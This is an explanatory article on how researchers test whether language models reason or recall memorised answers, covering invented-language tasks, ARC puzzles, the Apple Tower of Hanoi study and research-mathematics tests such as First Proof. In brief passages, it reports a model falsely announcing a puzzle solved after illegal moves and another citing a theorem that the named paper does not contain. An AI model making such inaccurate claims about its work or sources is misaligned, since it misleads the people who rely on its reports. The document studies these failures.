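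Longer reasoning did not remove the effect. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 percentage points on fictitious articles at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at its highest. Accuracy was usually lower when articles mixed real and invented details than when every detail was invented. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was lowest, at 91.9%, when 80% of the details were fictitious, perhaps because the model recalled facts about the remaining real names that conflicted with the document.

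*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores how far each token in a chain of thought seems to come from memorised patterns. Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones on ordinary versions of its tasks (0.392 compared with 0.356), but a lower one on rare versions (0.443 compared with 0.468). The differences are small, but they suggest that relying on memorised patterns can help a model with familiar problems and mislead it on unfamiliar ones.

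### Interpreting a drop in score

A model's score could drop from 96% to 92% on altered problems for several reasons. The model might have recalled the answers to four in every hundred of the original questions and worked out the rest. It might have reasoned about all of them, but the altered versions were slightly harder. It might also have made different random mistakes on the two sets. The average scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

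Comparing answers question by question gives more information. Sonnet 4.6 got the fictitious version wrong for 5.5% of the *MemoReason* questions it answered correctly about the real article, and the real version wrong for 2.1% of those it answered correctly about the fictitious one. The second figure roughly indicates how often answers change for reasons unrelated to familiarity, so the difference between the two is better evidence of an effect than either figure alone.

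Matching the difficulty of the original and altered problems is often the hardest part of designing these tests. Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier test, CofCa, for asking different questions about its real and fictitious material, so that one set could have been harder. Altering the conditions of a single problem can also change its difficulty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. They also asked models for a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose the note, which takes two steps instead of one.

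Testing people on altered problems can show whether the changes make the problems harder even for someone who reasons. Wu and colleagues argue that people could handle the changed rules given enough time, but did not test this. Jiang and Ferraro gave three people 100 questions, first with the original names and then with new ones. With the new names, the scores of the two people who did not know the programme changed by +0.9 and −2.7 percentage points. The score of the person who knew it fell by 7.2 points, which suggests that people also rely on familiar names. However, three people are too few to establish a baseline, and they may have remembered questions from the first round.

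A comprehension check, like the question about counting in base nine, can show that the model did not ignore or misread the change. It works best when its answer differs under the old and new rules. Asking for the number after 12 would be useless, because the answer is 13 in both base nine and base ten.

Good results on altered problems are also open to question. A model may have seen the altered version in training, as it probably has with addition in base 16, or it may know a template that still fits after the change. Researchers can sometimes search the training data for the altered version. They can also invent a rule for the test and state it only in the prompt.

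## Tests whose rules are given only in the prompt

When researchers invent a rule for a test and state it only in the prompt, a model cannot have stored the answers during training. But if the prompt also contains worked examples, the model may copy their pattern without using the rule. Suppose a prompt gives *cats chase-ka dogs* as the translation of "dogs chase cats" and *worms eat-ka birds* as the translation of "birds eat worms", and the model must then translate "girls read books". It can produce *books read-ka girls* by swapping the outer words and adding *-ka* to the middle one. If the prompt contains only the rule that the object comes first and the verb takes *-ka*, the model has no earlier answer to copy and must identify the object and verb in the sentence.

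### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues at the University of Vermont tested the strong parrot hypothesis, the claim that surface statistics of the training text explain everything a language model does. Their prompts gave the rules of invented languages in which familiar wording would lead a model away from the correct answer. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five model settings: GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 with and without a chain of thought, the open model OLMo 2, and a version of Meta's Llama 3 without post-training.

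The languages used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as *qw* and *jx*, or replaced words with digits. In the story and translation tasks, correct answers took more than twice as many tokens as English text of the same length, which suggests they were unlike ordinary training text. The researchers also searched eight collections of training text for phrases from the prompts and answers. The only match was a paraphrase of one rule, which appeared in unrelated passages about embroidery software and email links.

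For one family of rules, the model wrote stories under three conditions. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but listed the rare letter pairs. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the list.

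| Model setting | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with chain of thought | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3 without chain of thought | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

For the first three settings, the researchers removed text that was not part of the story, such as repetitions of the prompt. If the models had merely echoed unusual letters they had just read, the last two columns would be similar. They are similar only for Llama 3, whose results in those two conditions did not differ reliably. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts also differed in other ways.

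The second family required an extra, irrelevant verb beside each main verb, marked with the ending *-qw*. In a stricter version, the extra verb also had to be unrelated in meaning to the main one. This goes against a strong habit of English, in which neighbouring verbs usually concern the same subject. In all five settings, the models produced some double verbs, and the paired verbs were less alike in meaning under the stricter rule, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly. The study's performance score (higher is better) ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 for the first version and from 0.66 to 0.83 for the stricter one.

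The third family consisted of translations with answer keys. One task had about 15 rules for translating between two invented languages. In language A, verbs end in *-qw* for the past, *-jx* for the present and *-kz* for the future. In language B, *-jx* marks the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future. Language B also describes relatives in terms of time, so "Mary's mother" becomes "she-before-Mary", or *pxmqiMary*. The sentence "Mary spoke to her mother" is *Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw* in language A and *Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary* in language B. A model that copied the verb's ending from language A into language B would put the sentence in the future tense.

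The other translation task had about 17 rules and used digits for words. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-. The 0s are spaces, so the string divides into 354 (her), 756 (mother's), 8 (cat) and 95! (was happy), followed by a hyphen. The digit 7 means a male parent, and a 5 after it makes the parent female. After the verb "to be", a 5 marks the past tense. The prompt spelled out the digits as words, so the model could not copy any part of the answer.

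In the first translation task, all five settings came closer to the answer key than random strings did. That is easy to do, because repeating the original sentence would reproduce "Mary" and the verb stem *gjyqazk*. The digit task is a better test. There, Qwen3 with a chain of thought had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65, where 1 is the maximum. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 with a chain of thought occasionally matched the answer keys exactly, but most of its attempts contained errors. Its average for exact and near matches combined was 0.38 in the first task and 0.37 in the second.

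Some outputs began well and then fell into repetitive loops. Tasks with more rules were not always harder. Every model scored lower on writing a story in the new language, which had one main requirement, than on the double-verb tasks, which had two or three. The researchers suggest that models struggle most when they have to express familiar meanings in unfamiliar forms. They acknowledge that scores on such different tasks can be compared only roughly.

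A single output that surface statistics cannot explain would refute the strong parrot hypothesis. The exact translations come closest, since a system following familiar sequences would have almost no chance of producing them. The researchers present their result as this kind of existence argument, not as a demonstration of reasoning. All the models are now old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can do, but their age does not weaken the refutation.

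A critic who gives up the strong hypothesis can still argue for a weaker one, that a model answering a prompt about an invented language may draw on what it learned from ciphers, grammar exercises and puzzles about unknown languages in its training text. Bonial and colleagues' account, in which the prompt selects tendencies acquired in training, allows for this. Searching for exact phrases cannot rule it out.

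### Visual rule puzzles

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. Unlike the invented-language tests, the puzzles don't state the rule, so the solver has to work it out from the examples and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the solution to another should be of limited use.

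ARC-AGI-2 contains harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore to discover the rules and the goal. The table gives selected 2026 scores from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
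| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Good scores on the grid puzzles did not guarantee good scores on the games. GPT-5.6 was only a few points behind GPT-6 on the first two tests but more than 90 points behind on the third. A change in the testing software probably explains part of that gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. GPT-5.6's result predates ARC Prize's decision to report both arrangements, so it is probably more comparable with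 the 62.7%.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra also completed 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed the same level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, because an AI might need far more exploration to learn a game. A model that did not work out the rules would have to find solutions by chance, which should take many more actions. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules, but the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals.

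### Intended rules and shortcuts

A model can also solve a puzzle by a rule that the puzzle's designers did not intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Santa Fe Institute, tested for this in OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler grid puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and asked each model for the rule in words as well as the finished grid.

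The researchers compared every stated rule with the examples in the puzzle and with the designers' rule. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples without capturing that idea, and "incorrect" if it did not fit the examples. One person classified each rule and another reviewed the classification. In a separate check on 192 rules, pairs of judges agreed about 85% of the time.

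One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude produced this rule. Gemini's rule instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. It fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The numbers were arbitrary labels used to represent the picture as text, so the designers had not meant them to matter.

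In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude listed the colours that appeared least often, sorted their numbers and chose the second smallest. This rule happened to give the correct answer, so a score based only on the grid would not have revealed the shortcut.

o3 produced the correct grid 76% of the time when it was given the puzzles as text and could use Python, compared with 73% for people who saw the puzzles as pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

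The human figure is less certain than the others because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids. If all of those rules were shortcuts, which is unlikely, people would have used shortcuts about as often as o3. People also saw colours rather than numbers, so they could not have used the same shortcuts as o3. The researchers did not test whether people would use those shortcuts if they saw the numbers.

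The method assumes that the model used the rule it stated. The grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. This supports the method, although a model could produce a grid first and then find a rule to fit it.

Accuracy could also understate the models' ability. When o3 was given the puzzles as images, it produced correct grids for 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini produced correct grids for 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. When the models found the right rule but produced a wrong grid, it was often because they misjudged the grid's size.

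The shortcuts show that a model can work out a rule that fits a puzzle and still miss the idea that would work on other grids. They are not evidence of recall. Gemini's rule about sizes and colour numbers depended on details of that particular puzzle, so it is unlikely to have come from a stored solution.

More test grids for each rule would make such shortcuts easier to detect. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of ConceptARC's three. They tested models with published weights, which were weaker than the leading commercial ones. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

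If a model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. The best model's rate of about 24% therefore suggests that it found a dependable rule for some puzzles. On the rest, it may have used a rule that worked only for certain grids, or made mistakes applying the right rule. The models did best with positions, such as finding the centre, and worst with counting, ordering and comparing objects. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the grids about centres and 33% of those about counting.

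### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether models could keep following a known set of rules as problems grew longer. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the smallest *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest to its destination, then the others on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

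The other puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. A program checked every move. The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models up to 64,000 tokens.

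On the easiest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, or 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight, or 255 moves. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

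In another condition, the researchers put the algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy in the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because devising a solution should take more work than carrying one out. For the Tower of Hanoi, a likely explanation is that the models already knew the algorithm, which is in many programming textbooks, so supplying it would not help if their difficulty was in following it.

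Puzzle length does not fully explain the failures. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves of the three-pair version, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. The contrast between the two puzzles is better evidence of dependence on training data than the collapse is, because the model failed a short, less familiar puzzle and solved a longer, well-known one.

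### Replies to the Apple study

Critics objected that the test measured how much a model could write. A complete solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution. It reports very high accuracy from several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in under 5,000 tokens.

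That shows the models could supply a correct method without writing out every move, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard exercise that they could have recalled. The token limit also does not explain why failures began at eight disks, where 64,000 tokens allowed about 250 for each move, or why the models failed with three pairs in River Crossing.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles used by Shojaee and colleagues have no solution. They used a three-person boat for all versions with more than three pairs, but under the puzzle's rules that boat cannot get six or more pairs across. Failures at those sizes should not count against a model. The 11-move version does have a solution, so this objection does not explain that result.

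Shojaee and colleagues took the shorter chains of thought as a sign of a basic limit on how models use extra computation. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes another possibility, that the models recognised they could not complete the solution and reduced their effort. Giving up early would still be a failure, but different training might correct it.

Bubeck claims that a training quirk caused the failures and that newer models are free of it, which would fit this explanation. The Quanta Magazine article that quotes him does not identify the quirk or give results from a new test, and Bubeck said that "it would be interesting to revisit those results". The ARC-AGI-3 scores are only indirect evidence for his claim. They show that recent models can plan through unfamiliar games, but those games do not require a model to write out hundreds of moves from a known algorithm.

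### Long procedures and small errors

A model can apply a rule correctly at nearly every step and still almost never finish a long puzzle. If each move has the same chance *p* of being right, the chance of completing *m* moves without an error is *p*ᵐ. The table shows how quickly this chance falls in the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if each move is 99% reliable | If each move is 99.9% reliable |
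|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that got each move right 99% of the time would do fairly well with five disks and nearly always fail with eight, roughly as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. So the rate of complete solutions can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. People would also make mistakes if they had to write out hundreds of moves, and we wouldn't conclude from those mistakes that they can't reason.

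Random slips do not explain everything in the Apple results. They should occur after about the same number of moves on average, whatever the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed after fewer moves with 12 disks than with ten. Random slips explain its failure after about four moves in River Crossing even less well.

What a model does after an error also matters. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a chain of thought, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. It made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and announced at move 63 that all the disks were in place, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. A person might make the same slip, but someone keeping track of the disks would notice that the next moves were impossible.

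If a model fails to carry out a long procedure, it cannot apply that procedure reliably, but it may still be able to reason. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that this reliability matters whether or not one calls it reasoning.

Starting the Tower of Hanoi from an unusual but legal arrangement of disks would be one way to tell whether a model's errors are occasional slips or come from relying on familiar solutions. The rules would stay the same, but the usual list of moves would no longer work. A model that only makes occasional slips should do about as well as on a standard puzzle with the same number of moves, while one that relies on solutions it has seen should do much worse.

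## Tests on mathematics with no published answer

Invented puzzles keep stored answers out of a test, but most are small. Research mathematics has much harder problems with the same advantage. If nobody has published a proof of a statement, a model cannot have stored that proof in training. A correct proof is also much harder to guess than the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a model is very unlikely to write one by chance, because a single false essential step makes a long argument fail.

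A correct new proof rules out recall of the whole answer, but it doesn't show how much the model borrowed. The proof might follow a published proof of a similar theorem with small changes, or it might rest on an idea that nobody had used before. Mathematicians build on earlier work too, so the proof should be judged by whether the model adapted what it borrowed so that every step holds in the new case.

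### The First Proof project

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. For the first batch, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026, *First Proof*) posted ten questions that they had answered but not yet written about online, and planned to release the answers a week later. They chose questions with unpublished answers because models had become so good at searching the literature and rewording questions that it was hard to tell whether a model had solved a problem or found the answer.

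Entrants in the first batch ran their own systems with full internet access. The organisers did not verify how much human help the systems had or formally grade the results. There was also a small risk of leaks, because the organisers had tried out questions on commercial models. Even with data sharing turned off, Google kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30 days. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, solved six of the ten problems, according to a majority of experts.

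In June 2026, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tightened the rules. Each contributor supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They also recorded in advance what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find. They agreed not to discuss the problem with any AI system, except in a preliminary test through a service that retained no data.

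In that preliminary test, versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had up to 30 minutes per problem. The organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model searched and found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the remaining ten problems.

The organisers then ran four systems themselves, with no human input and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. They were ProofCouncil, led from ETH Zurich, and systems from UCLA and Princeton. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each solution. A solution passed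 if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil passed on six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system on five each, and the Princeton system on one. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, and the Princeton team reported signs of corrupted runs.

### A carried-over proof, a new one and an invented theorem

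Problem 2 concerned Möbius bands, which are strips whose ends are joined after a half twist. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper band of width 1 must be longer than √3, settling a conjecture from 1977. For First Proof, he asked for a proof of the same limit for surfaces made of triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others. His theorem doesn't cover such surfaces, so a system had to find its own proof or adapt his.

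Three systems solved the problem, all by translation. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, reusing its term "T-patterns" and its labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*, without citing the paper. But the solution also contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. The Princeton system applied Schwartz's theorem directly, as if the distortion made no difference, and failed.

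The successful systems had to adapt the steps of the theorem's proof to a different kind of surface, so remembering the theorem and copying its proof were not enough. But Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier solution could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could have found his central idea themselves.

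Problem 5 gives better evidence of originality. It concerned an equation for heat spreading along a rod under constant random disturbance, with an extra push wherever the temperature is zero. The question was whether the system could have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The three contributors had combined different kinds of expertise and needed four to five weeks to prove that it could not.

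ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion by a different route, combining known ingredients into a new proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless. It used a published tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to show that the push was small enough for a classical argument to apply. The contributors had used the lemma differently, and ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs.

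All four systems failed Problem 4, on how maps between four-dimensional boxes change areas. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil made real progress and stated clearly that its proof was incomplete.

Abouzaid and colleagues observe that systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. The table compares six of the ten problems.

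| Problem | Closest published work | Contributors' account of the time needed | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Möbius bands | Schwartz's proof for paper bands | About four years, on and off, for the original theorem | 3 of 4 |
| 4. Maps between boxes | A known technique, used in somewhat different situations | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Random heat equation | Papers on related equations that did not prove uniqueness | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
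| 6. Lattices from trees | Little, and the closest paper argued very differently | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |
| 7. A complex built from matchings | Similar definitions, but the object itself was new | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 10. Operator algebras | A similar argument for groups | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

Resemblance to published work does not fully explain these results. Problems 2 and 10 required adapting a published argument to a new setting, but no system passed on Problem 10, although two submissions had a workable strategy. Problems 6 and 7 had much less published work to copy from, yet six of the seven submissions on them passed. The time people needed does not explain the results any better, since two systems solved the problem that had taken months and none solved Guth's.

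The systems could also fetch papers during the test, so a solution that follows a published proof may have come from a downloaded file rather than from the model's weights. On nine of the problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took in between 60,000 and 150,000 tokens, far more than the questions contained, so it had probably read other material. For its separate retry of Problem 6, the log records almost no input. If the log is complete, the model wrote an essentially flawless proof without looking anything up. The proof used the same general strategy as the contributors' own unpublished proof.

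Problem 3, on probability, shows the opposite weakness. Its contributors' main insight was to connect it to a well-known conjecture in combinatorics, which let them use a published theorem. No system made this connection, although models are trained on a far wider range of text than any mathematician has read. ProofCouncil still passed by proving other cases of the result, including some that appeared to be new.

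### The third batch

In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Wrong answers could now earn negative scores, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they had no good proof. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra along with other models, solved nine problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had in June. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

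The exception to this progress was Humanize, a harness for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It cost about $2,000 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, but all of its submissions contained major errors. This suggests that success takes more than training on a lot of mathematics, since Moonshot can collect published papers too. But the companies do not disclose their training data, so the models may have been trained on different papers.

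Citations had improved since June but were still poor. Referees found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Missing citations make borrowing hard to measure, because only readers who already know the earlier work will notice the borrowing. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system but not which systems could search for papers, so the scores do not separate what was recalled from training from what was looked up.

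### When an "open" problem already has a solution

Tests that use unsolved problems don't need to keep answers secret, provided the problems really are unsolved. The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

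GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding a forgotten paper that may use different terminology is useful to mathematicians, but it doesn't show that the model can prove the result itself.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, treats such overlap as a matter of degree. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the details that announcements of AI results often omit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a range. At one end, the model reproduces a full solution from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that a solution can be hard to place in this range, since even a famous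 problem may need only an existing method with a small change that everyone had missed.

Tao also points out that developers announce successes but not failures. A model that solved ten problems out of 20 and one that solved ten out of 10,000 could lead to the same announcement. Developers often leave out how many attempts a result took and how much human help the model received. Even a short hint can matter a lot. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, often finds it much harder to discover the right lemma, or intermediate result, than to prove it. If an expert suggested the lemma, the model may have skipped the hardest step.

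### Open problems solved in 2026

Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved first were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The unit distance problem was better known. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can form two equilateral triangles that share a side, which gives five such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom count the result among a few that marked "a watershed moment", because mathematicians had written numerous papers on these problems without solving them.

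In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says almost all of the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, which would leave little room for human hints.

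The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. For many optimisation problems, the conjecture implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless the very widely held belief that P ≠ NP is false. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) comments on the release as a whole rather than this proof in particular. He sees "clever new ideas" throughout and expects mathematicians to find many uses for them once they understand them.

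Another of the papers concerned the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all these zeros have a real part of 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region whose width shrank towards zero. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8.

This proof combines new and existing methods. Leech and colleagues describe a new sieve, a tool number theorists use to count primes and similar numbers. But the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So a proof may draw heavily on existing methods and still reach a result that experts thought was out of reach.

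In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes recognising a trick from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, and Sauer had used it in several unexpected settings. Two papers that rely on the trick also appeared in the solutions, which he called deeply creative. This is recombination, but the model had to connect the trick to problems on which its inventors had not used it.

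The October release also illustrates Tao's point about failures. Another contributor to the collection, Henry Wilton, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. Leech and colleagues put the number of problems given to the model at about 4,000, which implies a success rate of about 9% if partial solutions count. That rate is impressive for open problems, but it does not show what the solved ones have in common. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

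*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November while working with internal Claude models. The result is far more famous than any in the October release. But it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than a proof from a single prompt, because Alpöge is an expert mathematician and may have supplied some of the main ideas.

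### FrontierMath Erdős

A controlled test can fix some of the problems that Tao describes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced one on 1 September. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. A model, working alone, had one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

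Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks standard results the argument relies on.

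In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom also compared its solutions when it resolved the same conjecture more than once. Its six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of another also used three, although two disproofs of a third were essentially the same. A model reproducing one stored proof would be unlikely to vary the argument this much.

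One of the extra solutions, GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, shows why novelty is hard to judge. The conjecture, from 1962, concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges, and trees, which are connected graphs without loops. According to the conjecture, a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, provided *n* is at least *k*. The proof begins by counting in two ways.

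Take a graph with *m* edges and list its points in any order. Count the pairs made up of an ordering and a later point that shares an edge with the first point in that ordering. Each edge has two ends that could come first, and the remaining points can follow in (*n* − 1)! orders, so there are 2*m*(*n* − 1)! pairs. For any given tree, an inductive argument shows that the number of pairs is at most

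*C* + (*k* − 2)*n*!

where *C* counts certain pairs that exist only if the graph contains the tree. If it does not, *C* is zero, and

2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!

Dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree.

Counting in two ways and induction are both standard techniques, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Yet mathematicians had proved many special cases of the conjecture over six decades without finding this proof. A new proof can therefore be hard to find even when its techniques are all familiar.

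By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned these solutions in training, because the latest published cutoff for any of those models was June 2026. For models with later cutoffs, testers will have to exclude the solved problems.

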